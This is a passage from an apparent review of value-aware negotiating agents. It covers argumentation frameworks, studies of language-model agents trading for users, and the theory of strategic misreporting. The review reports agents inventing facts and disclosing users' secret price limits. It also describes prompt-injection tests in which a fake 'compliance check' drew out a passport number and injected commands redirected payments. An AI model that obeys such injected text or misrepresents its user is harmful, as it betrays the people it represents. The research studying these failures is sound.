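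Reichert and colleagues suggest handling larger groups through a series of two-sided negotiations, but they haven't settled how to combine the results. Since each comparison uses a different person's grades, the results can be circular. The first user might give way to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

### Arguments and audiences

Grades work when the agents only have to compare people's conditions. But some disputes are about reasons, and one reason may undermine another or depend on a factual mistake. Researchers in formal argumentation represent such a dispute as a network of arguments, with an arrow from each argument to any that it attacks. This approach goes back to a 1995 paper by Phan Minh Dung. In its basic form, the network shows which arguments conflict but not what is at stake in them.

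Bench-Capon (2003), in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, added values to argumentation frameworks. In many practical disagreements neither side can prove the other wrong, so he makes an argument's strength depend on the value it promotes and on how its audience ranks that value. Under the rule in *Value-based Argumentation* (Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2021), one argument's attack on another succeeds unless the audience prefers the attacked argument's value to the attacking argument's value.

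Two arguments about the lift show how this works:

- Alice should go first because waiting is bad for her leg. This promotes health.
- Bob should go first because he would otherwise be late for his flight. This promotes punctuality.

Each argument attacks the other, since only one passenger can go first. Without values, the network gives no reason to choose between them.

| Audience's first priority | Attack on Alice's argument | Attack on Bob's argument | Who goes first |
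|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Fails | Succeeds | Alice |
| Punctuality | Succeeds | Fails | Bob |

A hospital might be the first kind of audience and an airline the second. They can agree on all the facts and on which arguments conflict and still reach different conclusions.

Because facts are not a matter of preference, Bench-Capon treats fact as a value that every audience ranks highest. If the departure board shows that Bob's flight is two hours late, an argument based on the board defeats his argument for both audiences.

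A ranking of values can't settle a conflict between two arguments that promote the same value. Frolov notes in *On the Bench-Capon Value-Based Argumentation Framework* that each audience is guaranteed a single non-empty solution as long as no circle of attacks consists entirely of arguments for one value. When two hospital patients both need to reach a doctor, their arguments form such a circle because both promote health. RobEthiChor can decide between them by grading injury above old age. A ranking also doesn't reflect how much of each value is at stake, so an audience that puts health first would make Bob miss his flight to spare Alice a minute's discomfort.

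### A council of stakeholders

When the people involved rank values differently, an agent needs a way to decide whose ranking to use. In *Building Jiminy Cricket*, Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2018) propose a design for an agent whose actions concern several kinds of stakeholder. Each stakeholder has an "avatar", software that argues on their behalf, because a person can't be on call for every decision.

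Their example is a smart home that monitors air quality and detects marijuana smoke in a teenager's room. It can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert the police as well. The stakeholders are the family, the manufacturer and the legal system, and their norms lead to these arguments:

| Argument | Source | Claim | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Parents | Telling the parents is enough, so don't alert the police | Health, responsibility, autonomy |
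| B | Law | A minor is breaking the law, so alert the police | Health, legality |
| C | Manufacturer | Respect customers' privacy, so don't alert the police | Good to consumers, privacy |
| D | Child | If the smoking is medical, it doesn't follow that it's illegal | None |
| E | Sensors and background knowledge | The smoking is recreational | None |

The agent first looks for sets of arguments it can accept together. No argument in such a set may attack another, and if an outside argument attacks one member, some member must attack it back. A set that meets these conditions and can't be enlarged without breaking them is a preferred extension. Argument E defeats D and nothing attacks E, which leaves two preferred extensions, {B, E}, which means alerting the police, and {A, C, E}, which means not alerting them.

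The agent then compares the values that each set promotes, using a ranking it has been given. In the example, the ranking from highest to lowest is legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good to consumers and health. Liao and colleagues consider two ways to compare the sets. Under the "democratic" principle, one set is at least as good as another if, for every value in the other set, it contains a value ranked at least as high. The set with legality wins, so the house alerts the police. Under the "elitist" principle, as they define it, one set is at least as good as another if the other set contains a value that ranks no higher than any value in the first. Both sets contain health, the lowest value, so each is at least as good as the other and the agent can't use this principle to decide.

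When the values are ranked in a single order, the democratic principle compares only the highest value in each set, and the elitist principle compares only the lowest, so the four other values in {A, C, E} make no difference. The decision therefore depends almost entirely on who sets the order. If responsibility and legality changed places, the democratic principle would favour {A, C, E}, and the house would leave the matter to the parents.

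Liao and colleagues expect certification authorities to supply rankings when they approve such systems for sale, and suggest that users could choose their own where little harm is possible. They acknowledge two unsolved problems: stakeholders may need a further round of argument to decide the ranking itself, and a stakeholder who enters norms last, after seeing everyone else's, may have an unfair advantage. Their "moral agreement" is only a set of arguments that can be accepted together under a given ranking, and the parents may still object to it.

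This design lets the agent explain its result. The house would report that it observed a child smoking marijuana, that one norm counts this as illegal, and that another requires it to alert the police about illegal behaviour. It would then go through the objections, saying that it rejected D because of E, and A and C because of B. Rejecting A and C because of B is circular on its own, since B is accepted only because A and C are rejected. Ranking legality above the other values breaks the circle, so an honest explanation has to mention that ranking.

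The 2018 work has no experiment. *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) is a longer version that resolves dilemmas in stages. According to *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), the agent first checks whether the relations among the arguments already settle the matter. If they don't, it combines the stakeholders' norms, because their joint expertise may remove the conflict. It decides which stakeholder takes priority only if both attempts fail, using rules that depend on the context, so it sometimes doesn't have to choose between them. For example, the manufacturer's norms allow reports to the police that the law requires, so the manufacturer has no reason to object once the legal norms are added.

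### Shared photographs

Unlike stakeholders in a smart home, who have different roles, friends who appear in a group photograph have much the same claim to it. Yet usually only the person who uploads it chooses who can see it. *ELVIRA* (Mosca and Such, 2021) presents an agent for resolving the resulting conflicts on social networks. Each person in the picture has an ELVIRA agent, and the agents work together to find a sharing policy for the whole group.

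ELVIRA considers both how much each person likes a policy and how far the policy promotes that person's moral values. These can favor different policies, and values can also break a tie in preferences. Suppose Frank, Ines and a third teammate are in a picture, and sharing it with friends satisfies their stated preferences exactly as well as sharing it with the whole school. If Ines ranks privacy highest and Frank cares little about audience size, their values give the agents a reason to choose friends only. ELVIRA is also "role-agnostic", meaning that the uploader gets no advantage over the others. Frank's agent would have to give Ines's wishes the same consideration whether he or she uploaded the picture.

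Mosca and Such evaluated ELVIRA with software simulations and two user studies. *An explainable assistant for multiuser privacy* (2022) reports results suggesting that the agent would achieve a better trade-off between utility and moral values than other published approaches, and that users would be more satisfied with its recommendations and explanations. Unlike RobEthiChor's tests and the 2018 Jiminy work, the user studies involved people. But their satisfaction may reflect either a good policy or a persuasive explanation, and someone who accepts a recommendation in a study hasn't yet experienced the consequences of publishing the picture.

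The method requires agents to share a lot of information. *PACCART* (2023), which presents a later privacy agent, points out that ELVIRA's agents all share the same knowledge and that the uploader's agent resolves the conflict for everyone, so users can't hide their preferences from that agent. Ines might have to let Frank's agent know whom she is avoiding, which could be as sensitive as the picture. PACCART's agents talk to each other and share only what they need to reach an agreement. An older agent, PANOLA, bids in an auction over the privacy of a picture. It discloses only its bids, but the loser can't learn the winner's reasons from a bid.

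Decisions about photographs can also wait longer than decisions about lifts, so an agent has time to ask its user when it isn't sure what they would want. ARIEL, the system in *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (2025), makes privacy decisions for one user by reasoning from that user's earlier decisions, and asks the user when those don't settle a new request. An agent that used this method before negotiating about a group photograph would interrupt its user less often than one that always asked, and would guess less often than one that never did.

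### What each approach has to know, reveal and explain

The approaches differ most in how much information leaves a user's own agent.

| | What the deciding agent must know | What users reveal | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobEthiChor | The other user's conditions, as far as disclosed, but not the grades | Conditions, one at a time, to the other robot | The totals show why a robot gave way, but no study has tested explanations on users |
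| Jiminy | Every stakeholder's norms and claims, and a ranking of values | All arguments, to one central program | A chain of norms, facts and defeated objections, untested in the 2018 work |
| ELVIRA | Everyone's sharing preferences and moral values | All of these, to the uploader's agent | Part of the design, and evaluated in two user studies |

RobEthiChor suits strangers because each robot needs little information about the other side. But both robots must use the same list of conditions. If Alice's profile has no grade for one of Bob's conditions, her robot gives that condition no weight, however serious it is. Jiminy and ELVIRA can consider options and reasons that a list of conditions leaves out, but someone has to run the program that collects everyone's information, and the others have to trust that program.

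Explanations can also reveal what an agent kept private during the negotiation. If the smart home tells the parents why it rejected each objection, they learn that their child claimed a medical reason for smoking. If Frank's agent explains why only friends can see the picture, it may reveal what Ines is worried about. An agent could give a less specific reason, such as that another person in the picture had a strong privacy concern, but the picture shows only three people, so Frank could probably guess who.

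At the lift, Alice's robot could tell her that the other passenger was elderly and about to miss his flight. It would have to tell her immediately, because it deletes what it learned about him once the mission is over. To answer a complaint from her the next day, the airport would need to keep some record of the negotiation and tell both passengers beforehand that it was doing so.

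## How well do language-model agents represent people in negotiations?

RobEthiChor's robots follow fixed rules, so anyone who knows Alice's grades can work out when her robot will give way. An agent built on a large language model usually gets a few paragraphs of instructions describing what its user wants, and it writes its own messages to the other side. Nobody can predict how well it will follow those instructions, so researchers have to test it.

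### Who the agents represented

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) came closest to everyday use. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. Their answers became the agents' instructions. The agents then traded on the office chat service for a week without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

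Anthropic also ran three copies of the market, in which the deals didn't count. In two of the four markets, including the real one, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each employee's agent had a 50% chance of using Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The organisers supplied each side's goals, so the agents carried out the competitors' tactics rather than their wishes. Other researchers invented the users entirely. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had agents haggle over real products. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market in which customers' agents deal with businesses' agents. *Faithful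 Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) gave agents a simulated user who could approve an offer or change the instructions partway through.

| Study | Users | What the agent knew about them | What it negotiated | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 69 employees | Answers from a short interview | Second-hand goods | Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Invented | Goals from the organisers, tactics from a competitor | A chair, a lease, a job | GPT-4o-mini |
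| Zhu and colleagues | Invented | A buyer's budget or a seller's costs | Electronics, vehicles, property | Nine, including o3, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 |
| Bansal and colleagues | Invented | A written request for items and amenities | Restaurant orders, contractors' services | Several, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Liu | Invented | Price limits, private facts, and when to ask for approval | 18 kinds of dispute and sale, such as refunds and medical bills | 17 models that anyone can download |

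Companies have since released stronger models than these, so the failure rates may already be out of date.

### Stronger models and better terms

In Project Deal, some items sold in both mixed markets, through Opus in one and Haiku in the other. Opus got $3.64 more for them on average. It sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Using all four markets, Anthropic estimates that for a given item Opus earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are sizeable, given the median price of $12. The estimates may be slightly high, because Opus may also have been better at finding promising deals.

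Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern with earlier models. They compared pairings on 39 negotiations that all the pairings had completed:

| Buyer's model | Seller's model | Discount from the retail price | Change in what buyers paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | (baseline) |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14.1% |

The average payment was about $1.4 million, so the most expensive properties dominate the last column. That column also understates the harm to the seller, whose costs don't fall with the price, so a 14% drop in revenue cuts profit by more than 14%.

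The seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. Changing the buyer's model shifted the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was selling, while changing the seller's model shifted it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was buying. In this setting, a shop could gain much more than a shopper by paying for a better agent. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining in supply chains, reports that a capable model can help both sides, since more capable models realised more of the total gains from trade and more reliably avoided contracts that left their own side worse off.

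A model's size does not reliably predict how well it will represent someone. Among models with around 30 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), Liu found that one handled 71% of its cases properly and another only 6%. Within a family of models, larger ones tended to do better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

The instructions people give their agents matter too, though the evidence is mixed. Every agent in the competition ran on GPT-4o-mini, so any differences came from people's instructions. The best overall entry told the agent that, before negotiating, it should work out its priorities, its acceptable price range and what the other side probably wanted. It reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations and claimed more value for its own side than 93% of the entries. In Project Deal, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically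 significant effect. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from higher asking prices. The two results are compatible, since competitors refined a whole strategy over several days while Anthropic's employees mostly described a bargaining style.

### Whether users notice a poor deal

Only Anthropic surveyed the people whom the agents represented. These employees rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's averaged 4.06. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker agent, Haiku, got worse deals and didn't notice.

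That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the data. Anthropic also asked employees to rank the four markets by what they had bought and sold. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. Statistical significance would have required at least 20 to prefer Opus, so the survey could easily have missed a real but modest preference. The employees were also judging mostly hypothetical deals, since only one of the four markets was real and they didn't yet know which.

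A user is unlikely to notice when a weaker agent gets them a worse deal. The owner of the folding bike could see that $38 was low only because the experiment also produced a sale at $65. Outside an experiment, nobody sees the deal that a better agent would have made. Fairness ratings also wouldn't show whether the user wanted the deal. One employee's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned. Anthropic was impressed by how accurately the agent had modelled his tastes, but the agent hadn't learned from a ten-minute interview that he didn't need another snowboard.

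### Keeping to the user's limits

Users' instructions to an agent usually include more than a single number. In a test case from *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, a man asks $15,000 for his car and would accept $12,000, but only from a serious buyer who has walked away from other options. He wants the agent to end the conversation if the buyer offers less than $11,500. The agent must also hide his eagerness to sell and his minimum price, even if the buyer asks directly for that price.

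Liu measured how often agents follow instructions like these. To succeed, an agent had to reach an agreement within the user's limits if one was possible and walk away if not, ask for approval when required, and keep the user's secrets. Depending on the model, agents succeeded in 6% to 75% of 1,435 cases. A simple program with hand-written rules succeeded in 92%, although Liu wrote it knowing how the cases were made.

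Agents usually kept to the price limit but often revealed it. Depending on the model, they agreed to terms worse than the limit in 1% to 26% of cases and told the other side the limit in 2% to 80%. In one case, a broadband company offered a customer $140 in compensation. Her agent, which used the most successful model in the study, asked for $165. It also threatened a formal complaint if the company paid less than $145, and the company paid exactly $145.

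This weakness also appears in models that people can't download. *Loyal Agents* reports that GPT-5.5 revealed a user's budget and lease requirements while negotiating a rental.

How much users lose when their agent reveals their limit depends on the other side. Liu's simulated opponent always offers exactly the limit once it learns what that is, which is harsher than most language models are today. Liu added a sentence revealing the limit to the agents' opening messages and compared the results with unaltered negotiations. Where both versions ended in a deal and the agent hadn't already revealed the limit, the added sentence lowered users' results by about 0.3 on a scale where 0 is a deal at the limit and 1 is the best deal available.

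Liu also tested whether agents adjust when a user changes her mind. In 30% of the situations, the simulated user tightened the limit at the third turn. Of the agreements that followed, 13% satisfied only the old limit. Neither study shows whether an agent would keep to its user's priorities over weeks of messages, since Liu's negotiations lasted no more than ten turns and Zhu and colleagues stopped theirs after 30 rounds.

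Sometimes an agent follows the other side's instructions instead of its user's. In prompt injection, a message contains text that looks like a command. Liu's simulated opponent sent one agent a fake "compliance check" asking for the customer's passport number and address, and the agent supplied both. Agents that received such commands followed them in 5% to 57% of cases, depending on the model. Bansal and colleagues put similar commands in businesses' descriptions of themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but agents using GPT-4o often sent all the payments to the business that had planted the commands.

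Agents can also misrepresent a user by inventing facts. In Project Deal, one employee offered colleagues a day with her dog, and another employee's agent said it had replied slowly because it was busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects the model was imitating a person writing online. The remark did no harm, but a landlord or an insurer might rely on an invented fact and hold the user to it.

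### Conceding and settling too early

In Bansal and colleagues' study, customers' agents chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and usually chose the third less than 10% of the time. Customers lose nothing by this if the offers are equally good, but it rewards businesses for replying quickly, and customers get a worse deal when a better offer arrives later.

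The researchers found signs of such losses when they varied how many businesses a search returned. With 100 results instead of 3, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may have worsened its performance. Bansal and colleagues suggest that longer lists led agents to contact unsuitable businesses and accept their early offers.

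Zhu and colleagues found that buyers' agents bargained less when they had more money to spend. The average discount varied by nearly 9 percentage points across budgets. Part of this gap is probably automatic, since an agent whose budget equals the wholesale price can buy only at a steep discount. But some agents with generous budgets paid more than the retail price, which is clearer evidence of weak bargaining. This often happened after the seller's agent learned the buyer's budget by asking for it and raised the price to match.

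An agent's tone affects how much it concedes. Vaccaro and colleagues scored each competitor's instructions for warmth and dominance. Agents with warmer instructions made more deals but got less from each one, while dominant agents got more from the deals they made. In the lease and job negotiations, where the two sides could trade concessions across issues, warm agents still earned more overall because they failed to reach a deal less often. An agent that seems to concede too much in one negotiation may therefore still serve its user well over many negotiations.

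Other agents make the opposite mistake and bargain for too long. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, weaker buyers with low budgets kept asking for discounts after the seller had named its lowest price, until the negotiation ran out of rounds. A fixed procedure can prevent this. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports that structured protocols raised the success rate to 100%. However, the same tests included an auction designed so that no bidder gains by misstating its preferences, and it worked as theory predicts with one model but hardly at all with another.

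Agents can often reach agreement and still represent their users poorly. In Liu's study, 48% of the 13,755 agreements that models reached involved an unacceptable price, a missing approval or a disclosed secret.

### Prices and values

All of this evidence concerns prices, delivery of a service, or a list of issues with points attached. None of the five studies tested whether two agents could find terms acceptable to both their users when the users' value priorities conflicted, such as when one puts privacy first and the other puts safety first. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trains a small model to represent people in six settings, but all six involve bargaining over prices or several issues, or finding a time to meet.

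In Project Deal, an employee called Mark told Claude that he was dealing with colleagues, wanted them to think of him as nice, and hoped to help them take up hobbies. A low price could therefore be a success for him, even though a test that scores every seller by revenue would count it as a failure. Anthropic reported prices, completed deals and satisfaction, so its results don't show whether Mark's agent acted on his generosity.

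*Learning to Negotiate* (2026) is among the studies that come closest to a negotiation over values. In it, two language-model agents with opposed values must agree on one plan in response to a request. The training uses 25 pairs of value descriptions, with values such as acting as fast as possible, following tradition, and always choosing the cheapest option. Another language model judges whether both agents have explicitly accepted the same plan.

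This setup differs from representing a person in important ways. A description that treats the cheapest option as always best allows no trade-offs, whereas a real user might pay a little more for much more privacy. The judge also checks only that the agents agree, so it would record a success even if the agent told to choose the cheapest option accepted an expensive plan.

*A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs* (2025) has models debate from different cultural positions and judges their consensus with utility functions based on Schwartz's theory of values. The scoring therefore accounts for values, but the parties are cultures rather than individual people.

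There is therefore very little evidence that language-model agents can negotiate between people's values. The results on price give some reason for caution, because an agent that reveals a price limit under mild pressure may also reveal why its user wants privacy. But they can't show whether an agent would recognise a compromise such as cropping a photograph, which requires understanding what each side cares about.

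### Ways of giving an agent its user's values

Once an agent has learned what its user values, the simplest way to make it act on those values is to describe the user in its instructions, as Anthropic did. The description is quick to change and easy for the user to read, but the model may not act on it. Liu found that giving one model a checklist of its duties to its user made no significant difference. Stricter instructions taken from *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* reduced breaches, but also cut the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 59% to 26%. Separate software that blocked unapproved commitments prevented nearly all of them, but it didn't check messages, so the agent kept revealing secrets.

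Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, changes the model itself. *Loyal Agents* trains models by rewarding each reply according to this formula:

reward = progress − 0.5 × leakage

Progress is a score from 0 to 1 for how far the reply advances the user's task without making concessions. Leakage is the share of the user's secrets that a second model can infer from the reply, with serious secrets counting for more. In single exchanges, training reduced leakage by 31 to 44 percentage points for models with 8 billion parameters.

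The 0.5 in the formula is a value judgement. Suppose one reply makes full progress but reveals half of the user's secrets by weight, while another makes a third of the progress and reveals nothing. The first scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and the second 0.33, so training favours the first. That suits a user who mainly wants the flat, but not one who is hiding from a former partner. Training would favour the discreet reply only if the 0.5 were raised above 1.34. *Model vs. User* (2026) similarly notes that fine-tuning a model on texts labelled with Schwartz's values can move it towards a chosen set of priorities, but those priorities are then fixed. Methods that adjust the model while it is running can adapt to each user.

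*Fair Agents* (Forster, Müllner and colleagues, 2026) reviews ways for AI agents to represent people in recommendation systems that serve several kinds of stakeholder, such as travellers, hotels and local residents. Some researchers write each stakeholder's role, aims and ranking rules into an agent's instructions. Another design gives students, parents and schools an agent each, and a separate negotiating agent builds a consensus among them. Forster and colleagues object that both approaches assume people's values can be set out as fixed policies, and say that researchers have paid little attention to identifying, checking and revising those values.

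They are also wary of letting language models settle matters by talking, because the agent that speaks first or most fluently can dominate. In their proposal, each stakeholder's agent ranks the options without seeing the other agents' policies, and a voting rule combines the rankings. The choice of rule can decide the result. Suppose that three agents rank four excursions:

| Agent | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
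|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller's | Old town | Lake | Museum | Vineyard |
| Hotels' | Old town | Lake | Museum | Vineyard |
| Residents' | Lake | Museum | Vineyard | Old town |

The Borda rule gives 3 points for first place, 2 for second and 1 for third. The lake wins with 7 points to the old town's 6, because the residents' agent put the old town last. The Copeland rule compares the options in pairs, and the old town wins because two of the three agents prefer it to each alternative. Residents worried about overcrowding would want the Borda rule, and hotels in the old town would want the Copeland rule.

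*Fair Agents* is only a proposal. Forster and colleagues built no system and report no experiment, though they list data and measures that a test could use. They cite one comparison, in which Uchoa and colleagues tested mediation by a language model against a voting rule. Mediation sometimes favoured marginalised groups, while voting tended to produce more total benefit. The comparison covered only one voting rule, so it can't show whether another rule would have protected those groups as well.

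## What happens when people or agents misstate their values?

In the vote on excursions, the Borda rule gave the lake 7 points and the old town 6. The hotels' agent preferred the old town. If it had lied and ranked the lake last instead of second, the lake would have scored 5 and the old town would have won. Methods for combining values or negotiating over them rely on what people and their agents report, and those people and agents can often get a result they prefer by misreporting.

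### Exaggerating a weight

Julia, Karim and Leo, the flatmates who share a home agent, have true privacy weights of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. Suppose Julia reports 1.0 and the others report their true weights.

| Rule | Everyone honest | Julia reports 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of the two extremes | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Mean | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Median | 0.20 | 0.20 |

In a building with 100 residents and the same two extremes, her lie would move the mean by only 0.001 but would still move the midpoint by 0.05. Liscio and colleagues point out that a single misreport can significantly change the result of egalitarian aggregation.

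A shift in the consensus matters only if it changes a decision. With the scores used earlier for the hall camera, the agent turns the camera off whenever the consensus weight for privacy is above one third. The honest mean of 0.40 is already above that, so Julia's lie gains her nothing. Karim and Leo want the camera on. If they both claim to give privacy no weight, the mean falls to 0.30 and the camera stays on. Julia can respond only by exaggerating too, which raises the mean to exactly one third, a tie, but the agent still can't tell that Karim cares about privacy.

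People do misstate their preferences when they can see that it helps them. In *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, Puppe and Rollmann (2021) had people in a laboratory divide a budget among public projects. Theory predicts extreme proposals under the mean rule, and participants made them when the best strategy was easy to identify. An agent that calculated its user's best strategy would make that strategy easy to identify in more cases.

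### Why the median resists

With the median rule, none of the flatmates can gain by lying. The median is Karim's own 0.2, so he is satisfied. Julia wants a higher figure, but any report above 0.2 leaves the median unchanged, and a report below 0.2 can only lower it. Leo wants a lower figure, but by misreporting he can only leave the median unchanged or raise it.

Conitzer and Walsh explain in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* that this works for any odd number of people with single-peaked preferences. Preferences are single-peaked when the options lie along a line and each person likes options less the further they lie, in either direction, from that person's one ideal point.

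Not all preferences have this shape. Suppose the camera can be off, on for half the night, or on all night. Julia wants it off and Karim wants half the night. Leo wants it on all night, but thinks half the night is the worst option because a burglar would wait until the camera turned off. If everyone is honest, the median is half the night. If Leo claims to want the camera off, the median becomes "off", which he prefers to half the night.

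Rollmann notes in *Voting over Resource Allocation* that the median rule also has many stable outcomes besides honesty, including some that are worse for everyone. For example, if all three flatmates reported 1.0, the median would be 1.0. Even Julia would prefer 0.9, but no one could change the result alone.

With three or more values, the weights have to add up to 1, but medians taken separately for each value may not. If Julia cares only about privacy, Karim only about safety and Leo only about comfort, the median weight of every value is 0, and rescaling can't make the medians add up to 1. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees* (2022) notes that rescaling a median can also reward lying.

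*Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (2019) studies a better method for the equivalent problem of dividing a budget. The program adds invented reports, called phantoms, to the real ones and moves all the phantoms at the same time until the medians add up to 1. In one version, three users get four phantoms, at 0, *t*, 2*t* and 3*t*. For these flatmates, the medians add up to 1 when *t* = 1/3, and each value gets a weight of 1/3. Reporting honestly is then each person's best strategy if they judge a result by the total gap between its weights and their own. This doesn't hold for every kind of single-peaked preference.

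### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite two years later proved that voting rules can't prevent profitable lies in general. The theorem covers any rule that picks one winner from at least three options without using chance, when people may rank the options in any order. Every such rule has at least one of these features:

- One particular person always gets their first choice.
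- Some option can never win.
- In some situations, a person gets a better result by misreporting their preferences.

Most users would reject a rule with either of the first two features, so any acceptable rule for choosing among three or more excursions will sometimes reward a lie. Gibbard's version also covers procedures other than votes, so replacing the vote with rounds of offers or grades for each option doesn't avoid the problem. If at least three outcomes are possible and no one party decides alone, some party's best move will depend on what it expects the others to do.

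Letting the rule use chance helps only a little. Gibbard later showed that if a rule gives nobody a reason to lie, it can do little more than draw one person at random and follow that person's wishes, or draw two options at random and hold a vote between them. The flat's agent could draw a name each evening. This would remove any reason to lie, but the agent would ignore two of its three users each time.

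The theorem doesn't imply that people will lie, or that a lie would help in most cases. The hotels' agent had to know the other rankings to be sure that its lie would work. Nobody can gain by lying in a majority vote between two options, such as camera on or off, or when the median is chosen and preferences are single-peaked. Payments can also remove the incentive to lie, by charging each person for the loss that their report causes others, but they require users to value everything in money.

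How hard it is to find a useful lie depends on the voting rule. A simple procedure can quickly find one under the Borda and Copeland rules. Conitzer and Walsh describe other rules, including the single transferable vote, for which no known method is quick in every case. Some researchers hoped that useful lies would be too hard to find, but an agent ranking four excursions could try all 24 possible rankings.

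Conitzer and Walsh also list harms of a manipulable voting rule. Better-informed voters cast more effective votes, everyone wastes effort on strategy, and nobody learns how popular the losing options really were. Users with weaker agents would be at a disadvantage similar to that of less-informed voters.

### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

The other theorem concerns bargaining between two parties. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, make these assumptions:

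- A seller has one indivisible object, and a buyer can pay money for it.
- Each knows what the object is worth to them. To the other side, that figure could be anything within a range, and the two ranges overlap.
- The two valuations are independent, and each side cares only about its own average gain.
- Either side can refuse to take part if it expects to lose.
- No outsider adds money.

Whatever bargaining procedure they use, the object will then sometimes end up with the person who values it less, because each side gains by misstating how much it values the object. A procedure that removed this incentive would need a subsidy.

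Suppose a buyer and a seller each value a bicycle at somewhere from $0 to $100, with every value equally likely. Both name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the average of the two. A seller who values the bicycle at $40 does best to ask for about $52, and a buyer who values it at $60 does best to offer about $48. The offer is below the asking price, so they make no deal, although any price between $40 and $60 would benefit both.

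Under these strategies, the buyer and seller trade only if the bicycle is worth at least $25 more to the buyer than to the seller, so they lose about 16% of the possible gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no procedure does better on average in this case without a subsidy, and that capturing all the gains would take a subsidy of at least $16.67 per negotiation. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that if the seller's median valuation is below the buyer's, at most half the possible gains are lost to private information.

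The theorem would apply to Charlie's photographs if he had the right to take them and the woman on the platform could pay him not to. Her agent would understate how much the pictures harmed her, to keep the price down, and his would overstate how much he needed them, so he would sometimes take a picture that harmed her more than it helped him. In the bicycle example, deals fail only when the two valuations are close, which is some reassurance for someone whose safety is at stake.

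The result doesn't carry over directly to the hospital and the government agency, which bargain over several features of a rule and can't pay each other. Figueroa and Skreta (2026) come slightly closer to this case in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, which studies two agents who negotiate over two assets.

The theorem applies only when the traders are unsure whether a deal is worthwhile. If the bicycle is worth at most $40 to any seller and at least $60 to any buyer, a fixed price of $50 always works. The theorem also assumes selfish traders, so it doesn't describe Mark, the Project Deal seller who wanted his colleagues to think he was nice.

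### Teaching an assistant that others also use

People can mislead an agent by what they do as well as by what they say. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that learns from several people and then acts to maximise their total benefit. A single user has every reason to teach an agent accurately because they share the same goal, but when there are several users, each gains by steering the agent towards what they want.

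Suppose the home agent decides how many evenings a week to turn the camera off by averaging what each flatmate does during a trial week. Julia would like 6 evenings, Karim 2 and Leo 1, so the average is 3 if they all act honestly. To bring it down to 2, Karim would have to turn the camera off on 3 × 2 − (6 + 1) = −1 evenings. The nearest he can get is 0, so he acts as if he never wants the camera off.

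Fickinger and colleagues apply the same calculation to a common form of inverse reinforcement learning, which matches the average features of everyone's demonstrations. They show that a program can quickly find the most useful misleading demonstration, even for tasks with many steps. Whether a user benefits from misleading the agent depends on the other users. In an earlier version of the work, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), a simulated person did best by acting honestly when the other person had overlapping priorities, but not when their priorities differed.

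Their remedy, which they call a collegial mechanism, is to learn from actions that have real consequences for the person who takes them. During the trial week, Karim would have to live with the camera on every evening, although he would like two evenings without it. Each person then maximises:

β × (benefit from their own demonstration) + (benefit from what the agent does later)

The number β measures how much the demonstration matters to the person relative to the agent's later action. Suppose benefits are whole numbers from 0 to *M*. A person who gives a misleading demonstration loses at least β and gains at most *M* from the agent's action, so lying always leaves them worse off if β is greater than *M*. Fickinger and colleagues define *M* as the most that a single step can be worth. A lie could gain the person more than that over a task with many steps, so it seems *M* should be the most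 that the whole task can be worth.

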